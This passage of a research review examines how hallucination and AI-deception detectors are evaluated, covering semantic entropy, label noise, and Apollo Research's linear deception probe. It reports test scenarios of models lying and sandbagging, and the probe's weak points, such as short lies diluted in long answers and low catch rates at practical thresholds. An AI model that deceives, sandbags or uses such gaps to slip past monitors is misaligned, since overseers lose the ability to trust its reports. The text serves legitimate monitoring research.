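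Part of this drop occurred because 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers came with documents too long for ReDeEP to process on Chen and colleagues' hardware, and they gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5. If comparisons involving those answers were right half the time, the AUROC on the rest would be about 0.63 to 0.66, still well below the RAGTruth figure. Other models wrote the TRIVIA+ answers, which may also have lowered the AUROC. On RAGTruth, including other models' answers lowered it by 0.01 for the 7B model and 0.07 for the 13B model.

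### Guidelines for testing hallucination detectors

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers start from a precise definition of hallucination, and then:

- compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the dataset, such as the task type;
- compare it with simple linear probes;
- train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if the method is supposedly unsupervised;
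- check that it respects logic, for example by scoring a statement and its negation in opposite ways;
- try to identify which part of an answer is wrong.

They add that results on RAGTruth should at least be reported separately for each task. They also prefer detectors for narrower problems, such as whether a model knows anything about a particular person or place, to a single detector for all hallucinations.

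The first three recommendations take little effort and would have exposed ReDeEP's problem before publication. The fourth matters most for a detector whose developers claim it reads a model's internal representation of truth. Showing which part of an answer is wrong helps a reviewer, but a detector could be useful without doing so. Dubanowska and colleagues accept that their results don't prove transfer is impossible, since other methods or pairs of datasets might do better.

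### Detectors that transferred better

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026, *Grounding Probes*) give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a second language model, the observer, and train a logistic regression on the observer's activations. The method needs only text from the monitored model, so it works even for models available only through a commercial interface. They trained it on RAGTruth with four different observers, then tested it, without further training, on HaluEval, a benchmark with different sources and labels.

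| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858 to 0.870 | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| Summarisation | 0.770 to 0.838 | 0.643 to 0.704 |
| Data-to-text | 0.861 to 0.880 | Not in HaluEval |
| Dialogue | Not in RAGTruth | 0.682 to 0.804 |

These results are reported separately for each task. All are above chance, and those for question answering are good. Pooling the tasks would have raised this detector's AUROC too, though much less than ReDeEP's. With the largest observer, the pooled AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.894 and the average over the three tasks was 0.859. Answer length alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell by just 0.013.

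However, HaluEval's question-answering data is an easy test. Its hallucinations come from a model that the developers prompted to give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained on that data reached an AUROC of 0.999, while the same method reached 0.871 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. The drop on summaries, a task that was included in the probe's training data, may better indicate how the probe would perform on new material.

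These probes probably transferred when the earlier ones didn't partly because their target was easier, and the training method may also have helped. Dubanowska and colleagues used the activations at a single token, while Rathmayr and colleagues averaged them over the whole answer, which raised the AUROC by at least 0.07 in their comparisons. Rathmayr and colleagues also limited the number of directions the probe could use. Without that limit, and with default settings, a probe on the largest observer ranked its training answers almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.801 on the test set. They trained on 15,090 answers from six models, and leaving out one model's answers lowered the AUROC on that model by at most about 0.02.

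The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. With the largest observer, the default threshold gave an F1 score of 0.763 on RAGTruth as a whole (F1 is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate). On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinated about 10% of the time, F1 fell to about 0.40. F1 tends to fall with the base rate anyway, but Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that anyone with a different base rate must set their own threshold.

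Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, took a different approach. They have the model continue a conversation about its own answer for 20 turns and score every turn with SAPLMA. If S(k) is the score at turn k, the detector uses the largest value of

|S(k + 1) − 2S(k) + S(k − 1)|,

which is high when the score suddenly jumps and falls back. If SAPLMA's scores are all too high by the same amount on a new dataset, the error cancels out. Deng and colleagues trained on one of six datasets and tested on the other five, and the average value for hallucinated answers was more than twice that for correct ones. The values for hallucinated answers also varied more, so the averages don't show how often the two groups overlap. Deng and colleagues report better detection across datasets than with SAPLMA alone, but the method needs 19 extra replies for every answer it checks.

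Small design choices can greatly affect how well a detector transfers. One detector in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) changes keywords in the prompt and measures how the model's activations respond. When it changed random words instead, its AUROC on new domains fell by 0.09 to 0.22, depending on the model.

Comparisons across many datasets don't show that any one detector is best overall. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, covering tasks from trivia to code, with the same prompts and labelling method throughout. The best results came from detectors with more access to the model, but more access did not reliably improve performance. How well a detector worked depended on the task and the monitored model.

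## Semantic entropy: when the labels decide the score

People marked the unsupported details in RAGTruth by hand. Most question-answering benchmarks use cheaper automatic labels, and mistakes in those labels can raise or lower a detector's AUROC without any change to the detector. Semantic entropy, the best-known black-box detector, is a useful case because researchers have tested it with several kinds of label.

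### Ten answers, three meanings

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and have a language model group them by meaning. They also take one answer at low temperature, which they treat as the model's main answer and mark as right or wrong.

Suppose someone asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the ten sampled answers give three different years.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
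|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 (correct) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1859 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1956 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Counting wordings instead of meanings would give 2.30 for any ten differently worded answers, even if all ten gave the correct year. The table uses the black-box version, which counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two versions performed about equally well.

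The score describes the model's uncertainty about the question, so it can be high when the main answer is correct, as it would probably be here. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, some sampled answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The year alone doesn't entail the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

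### The original results

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had those passages.

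Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the model's activations. The regression did worse when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy has no trained weights, so it can't overfit in this way, but its users still have to choose a threshold.

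They also adapted the method to longer texts. They split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and they averaged the resulting entropies for each claim. The count-based version was better at ranking false claims above true ones than two methods that prompted GPT-4 to judge whether the claim was true.

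The researchers labelled the biography claims by hand. For the five datasets, they used GPT-4 to label whether each main answer meant the same as the reference answer, and they checked a sample of these labels against human judgement. They used word overlap only in a side experiment with very short answers, because it fails on full sentences.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can catch errors that vary between samples but not those that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on these two kinds of error separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using four models and two datasets. They counted an error as consistent if 15 sampled answers and the main answer all had the same wrong meaning.

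On varying errors, semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. On consistent errors they ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost from the definition, since the researchers selected those errors for their lack of variation. What it means in practice depends on how common such errors are. If the correct answers are the same in both tests, the AUROC for all errors together is

share of consistent errors × AUROC on them + share of varying errors × AUROC on them.

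For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.52 for consistent errors and 0.92 for other errors. If a fifth of the model's errors were consistent, the combined AUROC would be 0.84, and if half were, it would be 0.72. This is a case-mix effect like the one in the sepsis studies.

Tan, Sun and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but semantic entropy will miss a larger share of them. Using a second model may help, because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, even when the probes were trained on a different dataset.

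### Labels based on word overlap

Many later papers on hallucination detection label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the length of the sequence divided by the length of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, and papers commonly count any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination.

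Janiak and colleagues (2025) give examples of how this fails in *The Illusion of Progress*. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference answer was "1813", which matched one of the reply's twelve words, so the correct reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule counts it as a hallucination. In another example, a model answered that a television season had 23 episodes when the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and the rule counts it as correct.

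More generally, a correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1). Any such answer with six or more words counts as a hallucination, so the label depends heavily on length.

Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B to compare the labels with human judgement. Only 40% of the answers that word overlap marked as hallucinations were wrong by human consensus, compared with 74% of those marked by the language model GPT-4o mini. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. These figures exaggerate how often each method errs on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed.

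The results for whole datasets don't have this problem. On NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions, Mistral got 7.8% of answers right according to word overlap and 39.0% according to GPT-4o mini. So at least a third of the answers that word overlap marked as hallucinations were correct according to GPT-4o mini. The gap narrowed when the prompt included examples of short answers. With such examples, Llama 3.1 8B got 28.1% right according to word overlap and 29.2% according to GPT-4o mini.

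### How the detectors' scores changed

Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors on the same answers with both sets of labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three datasets, for prompts without example answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore measures how much the activations differ between repeated answers. The length rule treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinations.

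| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Counting words beats every other detector in the table on both models when the labels come from word overlap, but semantic entropy does best on both when the labels come from the judge. A developer who used word-overlap labels to choose between these methods would have wrongly picked word counting.

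The paper's most quoted result is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity on one dataset. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop. The 45.9% figure comes from dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the original one.

Wrong answers tended to be longer even by the judge's labels, so length still carries some information about correctness. When the prompt included example answers, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger for Llama (0.721 compared with 0.773). A new detector should therefore have to beat a length rule by a clear margin.

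The judge's labels also have a weakness, because they class refusals as hallucinations. With example answers in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions on SQuAD. A detector that flags "I don't know" is scored as correct, although the model has made no false statement.

These findings don't undermine the main results of Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 labels, but they do affect later work. In August 2025, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli still used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labeled the question safe if at least 18 passed. Their otherwise careful method combines several detectors and limits the false alarm rate in advance by comparing each new score with the scores of questions labeled safe. Because those labels depend on word overlap,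 a question that the model always answers correctly in long sentences may not count as safe, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when their reference standard contains errors. Hospitals increasingly use language models to extract diagnoses from radiology reports, and researchers then use those diagnoses as labels to test AI systems that read the images. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated what happens when some of those labels are wrong.

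In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the AI system under test is perfect. The language model labels every sick patient correctly but also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as sick. The perfect system therefore flags only 1,000 of the 1,900 patients labelled sick, so its apparent sensitivity is 53%. The paper's abstract gives the labelling error among healthy patients as 5%, but the results section gives 10%, which is the rate that produces 53%. An error of 5% would give 69%.

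The size of the bias depends on the base rate. If 30% of patients have the disease, the same labelling error reduces the apparent sensitivity only to 81%. If 90% have it, mislabelling healthy patients has little effect, but labelling 10% of the sick patients as healthy reduces the perfect system's apparent specificity to 53%.

AUROC is often described as independent of the base rate, but that holds only if the labels are correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derived a formula for the measured AUROC when label errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. It simplifies to

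measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1),

where a is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b is the share of answers labelled false that really are false. With perfect labels, a + b − 1 equals 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5.

Suppose a judge correctly labels 95% of false answers and 95% of correct answers, and a detector's true AUROC is 0.80. If half of all answers are false, 95% of the judge's "false" labels and 95% of its "correct" labels are right, and the measured AUROC is 0.77. If only 5% of answers are false, half of the judge's "false" labels are wrong, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.65. A detector could therefore seem to get worse as the monitored model becomes more accurate, even if the detector and the judge work as before.

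### Errors that labels and detectors share

Label errors that are unrelated to a detector's errors make it look worse than it is, but they don't change which detector ranks highest, except by chance. Errors that the labels and the detector share can change the ranking. For example, if labels based on word overlap mark long correct answers as false, and a detector gives long answers high hallucination scores, its false alarms on those answers are counted as correct.

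In one set-up that Chavoshi and colleagues describe, using simulated medical data, the system's true sensitivity is 80% and the labels are 90% accurate. The apparent sensitivity is 62% if the system and the labels share as few mistakes as possible. If they share as many as possible, it could reach 91% by the paper's own counts, although the paper gives the upper limit as 82%.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven kinds of label on four models and four datasets to look for errors that detectors and labels share. Simple rules based on answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap but came last when they came from language-model judges. The judges also agreed most closely with human ratings of 450 answers. One detector that benefits from shared errors uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each token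 probability is below 1, so longer answers look less certain.

They recommend using language-model judges and checking them against human labels before each new use. They also warn that a judge may share errors with a detector that uses the same language model. Semantic entropy poses a similar risk because it uses a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is also the judge's task. If the detector and the judge both treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different, a false alarm on a correct answer would count as a success.

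A human check is most useful on a random sample of answers, since a sample chosen for disagreements can't give reliable values of a and b. Researchers could put those values into the formula to estimate the true AUROC, provided they first establish that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, for example by comparing the lengths of the answers the judge labels correctly and incorrectly.

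### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since tested semantic entropy on newer models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods without promoting one of their own. They used 500 questions from each dataset, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-5.1 label the main answers. Two other papers, *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) and *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), use the original method as a baseline for new ones. The latter reuses the original five datasets and one of the original models, Falcon-7B-Instruct.

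| Source | Monitored model | AUROC of semantic entropy, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedding Semantic Entropy* | Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.665 to 0.831 |
| Wang and Zhang | Qwen3-4B | 0.736 to 0.810 |
| | Qwen3-30B | 0.713 to 0.824 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.728 to 0.816 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 0.693 to 0.749 |
| *Improved Confidence Estimates* | GPT-4.1 | 0.614 to 0.754 |
| | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.622 to 0.778 |
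| | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.660 to 0.725 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.535 to 0.746 |

Semantic entropy still does better than chance, but its AUROC is usually below the original average of 0.790. Even on Falcon, it averaged 0.740 over the five datasets. The results for GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 are consistent with stronger models making fewer errors that semantic entropy can catch, but there are other possible explanations. Wang and Zhang sampled five answers instead of ten, so the count-based score can take only seven values and many answers tie. GPT-5-mini also answered about 95% of the questions in one dataset correctly. This left only about 25 errors, so the 95% confidence interval around its lowest AUROC is wide, from roughly 0.57 to 0.81. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

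Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset in Wang and Zhang's main comparison, the AUROC of semantic entropy had a standard deviation of 0.046, some of which is sampling error. That is close to the 0.055 that van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated for cardiovascular models. But all twelve combinations involve answering questions with known answers, and the same judge produced all the labels, so the AUROC would probably vary more across a wider range of uses.

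Black-box detectors with trained weights need a stricter test. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains one on the answers of seven models, applies it to thirteen other models without refitting, compares it with a length rule, and measures calibration as well as AUROC. This design is close to external validation in medicine.

### Calibration

To check calibration, Wang and Zhang set aside 50 questions per dataset for adjustments such as converting entropies to probabilities. They then sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, a measure called expected calibration error. For semantic entropy, the average error was 16 percentage points, ranging from 7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on trivia to 33 for Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of harder questions. Qwen3-4B answered only about a quarter of the HotpotQA questions correctly.

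Other papers report larger calibration errors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy on one dataset, with a calibration error of 66 points. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, with a calibration error of 28 points, for a detector that builds on the logical relations between answers. These errors depend partly on how the researchers converted the scores, so they are hard to compare between papers. But they show that a user can't read such a score as the chance that an answer is wrong.

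Asking the model for its own confidence worked better than semantic entropy in Wang and Zhang's comparison. In the best version, the model lists several possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". A single reply gave an average AUROC of 0.771 and a calibration error of 14 points, about the same as semantic entropy with five samples. Combining five replies raised the average AUROC to 0.825 and reduced the calibration error to 9 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods produce slightly different main answers. The advantage also needs checking against human labels, since Santilli and colleagues suggest that wording or writing style might influence both a model's stated confidence and a judge's verdict.

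## Apollo Research's deception probe: thresholds, false alarms and base rates

Users of semantic entropy have to choose their own threshold. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a probe with a method for setting its threshold, and other teams have since examined both. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the probe.

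### How the probe works

The main version of the probe uses the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained the probe on simple factual statements presented as the model's own replies. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The reply is the same both times, so the probe can't use its wording to distinguish the two cases.

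Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the developers also drop the last five tokens of each statement. A training example might end at "The blue whale is the", before the statement can become true or false. The developers then train a logistic regression on the activations of one layer to distinguish the honest copies from the dishonest ones. They want the probe to detect an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about.

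For a new answer, the probe gives every token a score and averages them. If the m tokens have scores s₁ to sₘ, the answer's score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m.

Averaging token scores reduces noise, but it can hide a short lie in a long answer. Suppose each token of a ten-token lie scores 4 and every honest token scores 0. A 200-token answer containing the lie would average only 0.2. Using the highest token score would avoid this, but then one odd token could set off an alarm.

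The developers set the threshold by running the probe on the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and aiming to flag 1% of those answers. This method is attractive because it needs no labelled lies from the setting where people will use the probe.

### The reported results and their caveats

The tests were quite unlike the training data. In the Roleplaying set, the model plays someone with a reason to lie, such as an athlete with a swollen ankle who wants the coach to let them compete. In another set, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a third, in which the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information,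 giving it a chance to lie.

Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for the probe on datasets such as sandbagging and insider trading, and Cooney and colleagues cite a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are impressive for a probe trained on short facts. The tests come close to external validation on new tasks, but not on a new monitored model.

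Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. They also found that the threshold was unstable, since a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies the probe caught.

There are also doubts about the labels. Gupta and colleagues cite the study as one that relied on a language model to grade answers without reporting any manual check. Smith and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the probe, question whether the insider-trading test contains the kind of deception that matters most for safety, because the model may only be following an instruction to play a deceptive character, without trying to mislead a real person.

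### The threshold error

Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method averages the token scores in each answer and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead pooled all the answers' token scores and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it. When they corrected this, the true positive rate on the Roleplaying set fell from 96% to 73.2%. They give no corrected figures for insider trading or sandbagging.

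Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate, which is surprising. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so one would expect the token-based threshold to be the stricter one. Differences in answer length could explain the result. Suppose 980 of 1,000 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, and the other 20 have five tokens each and unusually high scores. The short answers supply only 0.05% of the tokens, so they barely affect a token-based threshold. But they are 2% of the answers, so a threshold that flags 1% of answers has to be high enough to leave half of them unflagged.

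Whatever the cause, the corrected threshold must be higher than the original, because the same probe now catches fewer lies. The original threshold therefore flagged more than the stated 1% of ordinary answers when it produced the 96% figure. The AUROC was unaffected, because the error did not change how the probe ranked answers. Apollo's release of its code allowed another team to find the error.

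The same mismatch can arise with agents, which carry out a task over many turns. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents that handled emails, purchases and payments. They counted a deceptive run as caught if any token passed the threshold, but they set the threshold by the share of neutral turns it flagged. Runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of honest 16-turn runs. The real figure may be lower, because turns in the same run resemble each other. A company that investigates whole runs still needs the false positive rate per run.

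### Honest answers that set off the alarm

Even a correctly calculated false-alarm rate of 1% applies only to answers like those in Alpaca. Two Apollo probes, one trained on the pairs of facts and the other on the Roleplaying set, often flagged Gupta and colleagues' deceptive-looking texts. Those texts were honest, so every alarm in these tests was false.

| Honest text | Probe trained on fact pairs | Probe trained on role-play |
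|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting an actor's line | 87% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% | Below 36% |

In the sarcasm test, the model called the Mona Lisa an utterly unknown masterpiece. In the game, it said the Eiffel Tower is a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. The user had asked for these false statements, so nobody was deceived. In the recital test, an actor rehearses a student's false excuse that a grandmother had urgent surgery.

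Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or the subject of deception. The tests differ in ways that make it hard to say which matters most. In their published example, the alien names Russia as the largest country, which is true, so the alien may have set off fewer alarms because it said fewer false things. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model repeated a lie but added a sentence or two of honest commentary around it, which could have lowered the average score. The actor's line had no surrounding text. Gupta and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other probes or models.

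Natarajan and colleagues found a similar false alarm when they used Apollo's prompts to train a probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, it answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. They suggest that the probe may give high scores to truthful answers when the role calls for a lie. On one set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers above lies.

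### One lie in a thousand answers

If a company runs the probe on 100,000 answers, 100 of which are lies, a false positive rate of 1% produces 999 false alarms from the 99,900 honest answers. The last row of the table assumes that 2% of the honest answers are sarcasm or role-play and that the probe flags 90% of those.

| | Lies caught | Lies missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
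| True positive rate as reported (96%) | 96 | 4 | 999 | 9% |
| Corrected rate (73.2%) | 73 | 27 | 999 | 7% |
| Corrected rate, with some sarcasm and role-play | 73 | 27 | 2,777 | 3% |

The correction hardly changes how much a reviewer can trust an alarm, but it means nearly seven times as many missed lies. A small amount of unusual traffic lowers the positive predictive value more than the correction does, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary instructions is not enough for a company whose users write fiction.

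*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against fraud. If one in every 1,000 interactions is an attack, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions has a positive predictive value of 47.4%. If it wrongly intervened in 1% of them, the value would be about 8%. The paper recommends reporting results for a plausible range of base rates, since the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests checking only important decisions, such as large transfers, where deception may be more common.

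Nobody knows the base rate of lies in ordinary use, and it probably differs a lot between models. Zhang and colleagues put nine models under pressure, for example with broken tools or orders from a supposed authority. The share of runs that a language model judged deceptive ranged from 0 of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a quarter of answers were lies, about 96% of the Apollo probe's alarms would be correct at its corrected rates. But the pressure in these tests was deliberate, so the results don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Zero deceptive runs out of 472 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8% under the same pressure.

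An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful, because it raises the chance that an answer is a lie from 0.1% to about 7%. If a second, independent detector had the same error rates, running it on the 1,072 flagged answers would leave about 64 alarms, of which 54 would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a sarcastic answer might mislead both.

### Net benefit and decision curves

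Net benefit, which weighs missed cases against false alarms, can show whether 999 false alarms are too many:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives, n the number of cases, and p the lowest probability at which one would act. Someone who would read a transcript if it had a 5% chance of containing a lie accepts 19 unnecessary checks for every lie found. The formula therefore counts each false alarm as costing 1/19 of the value of catching a lie.

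Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows how this relates to the positive predictive value. Net benefit is above zero when TP is greater than FP × p/(1 − p), which is the same as

TP/(TP + FP) > p.

An alarm is therefore better than doing nothing only if the share of alarms that are correct exceeds the probability at which one would act. The corrected probe raises 999 false alarms and catches 73.2 lies, or 13.6 false alarms per lie caught. Using it is better than doing nothing only for someone who would accept that ratio, which means acting on a probability below 6.8%. With the sarcasm and role-play included, they would have to accept about 38 false alarms per lie caught.

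The next table compares the net benefit of using the probe with that of checking every answer, per 100,000 answers. One unit of net benefit is equivalent to catching one lie with no false alarms.

| Probability at which one would act | Acceptable false alarms per lie | Net benefit of the alarm | Net benefit of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 73 | 80 |
| 1% | 99 | 63 | −909 |
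| 5% | 19 | 21 | −5,158 |
| 10% | 9 | −38 | −11,000 |

Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. When p is 10%, the company would be better off without the alarm, and when p is 0.02%, it should read every answer. By Hoessly's second rule, an alarm is better than checking every answer if the share of lies among the unflagged answers is below p. Here that share is about one in 3,700, or 0.027%, so the alarm is the best of the three options when p is between 0.027% and 6.8%.

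A decision curve plots net benefit against p, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A clinical model's alarm threshold changes with p, because doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least p. The Apollo probe's score isn't a probability, so the table keeps its threshold fixed and changes only the value placed on a false alarm. To draw a full decision curve, researchers would first have to convert the scores to calibrated probabilities. If the converted scores overestimated risk, harmless answers would cross the threshold and net benefit could fall below zero.

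Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if p doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of a particular action. If reading a flagged transcript takes five minutes, reading all 1,072 takes 89 hours, or a little over an hour for each lie found. That may be worthwhile for an auditor looking for sabotage. But the alarms would be a poor reason to block the answers automatically, because customers would lose 999 honest ones. Net benefit calculated from a small test is also uncertain, and Hoessly advises showing that uncertainty on the curve.

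### The dispute over AUROC

Many papers on deception probes report only AUROC, which includes performance at false positive rates too high for any reviewer to work with. A detector that catches no lies until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and then catches all of them, has an AUROC of 0.99 but is useless to anyone who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.5%.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of lies at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 20% of lies above every honest answer and ranks the rest at random. Its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and it can catch a fifth of the lies with no false alarms. A second detector scores lies slightly higher than honest answers on average, and both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. It can also have an AUROC of 0.6, but it would then catch only about 2.5% of lies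 at a false positive rate of 1%.

Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of measure. They replayed the agents' runs through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect explicit false claims. On real runs by Gemini models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 (57%) |
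| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The 19% is based on only 37 deceptive runs, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 34%. Even 34% is far lower than most readers would guess from an AUROC of 0.979.

AUROC can also lead researchers to claim too much about false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues raised the AUROC on the difficult pressure questions from 0.374 to 0.697 by choosing a different pair of training prompts for each kind of deception. They conclude that such probes substantially reduce the burden of false positives. The higher AUROC means better ranking overall, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms would remain at a threshold someone might use. Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied prompts from that work and tested it with a fixed threshold. Across 31 models, its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original version. They did not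 match the prompts to each kind of lie, so their result doesn't directly test the targeted approach.

AUROC is still useful because a threshold is easier to replace than a detector, and AUROC can show whether a detector with a poor threshold is worth keeping. Cooney and colleagues found that, on models trained to lie, the Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to chance, but an AUROC of 0.75. A team that looked only at balanced accuracy might have abandoned the probe, even though it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. A new threshold could improve its balanced accuracy if the team had labelled examples from the new setting.

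AUROC is also less sensitive to small choices, such as which layer to probe. When Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in AUROC, while the wording of the prompts explained 70.6%. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that changing the layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught at their threshold. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it avoids some of this noise when researchers compare ways of training a probe.

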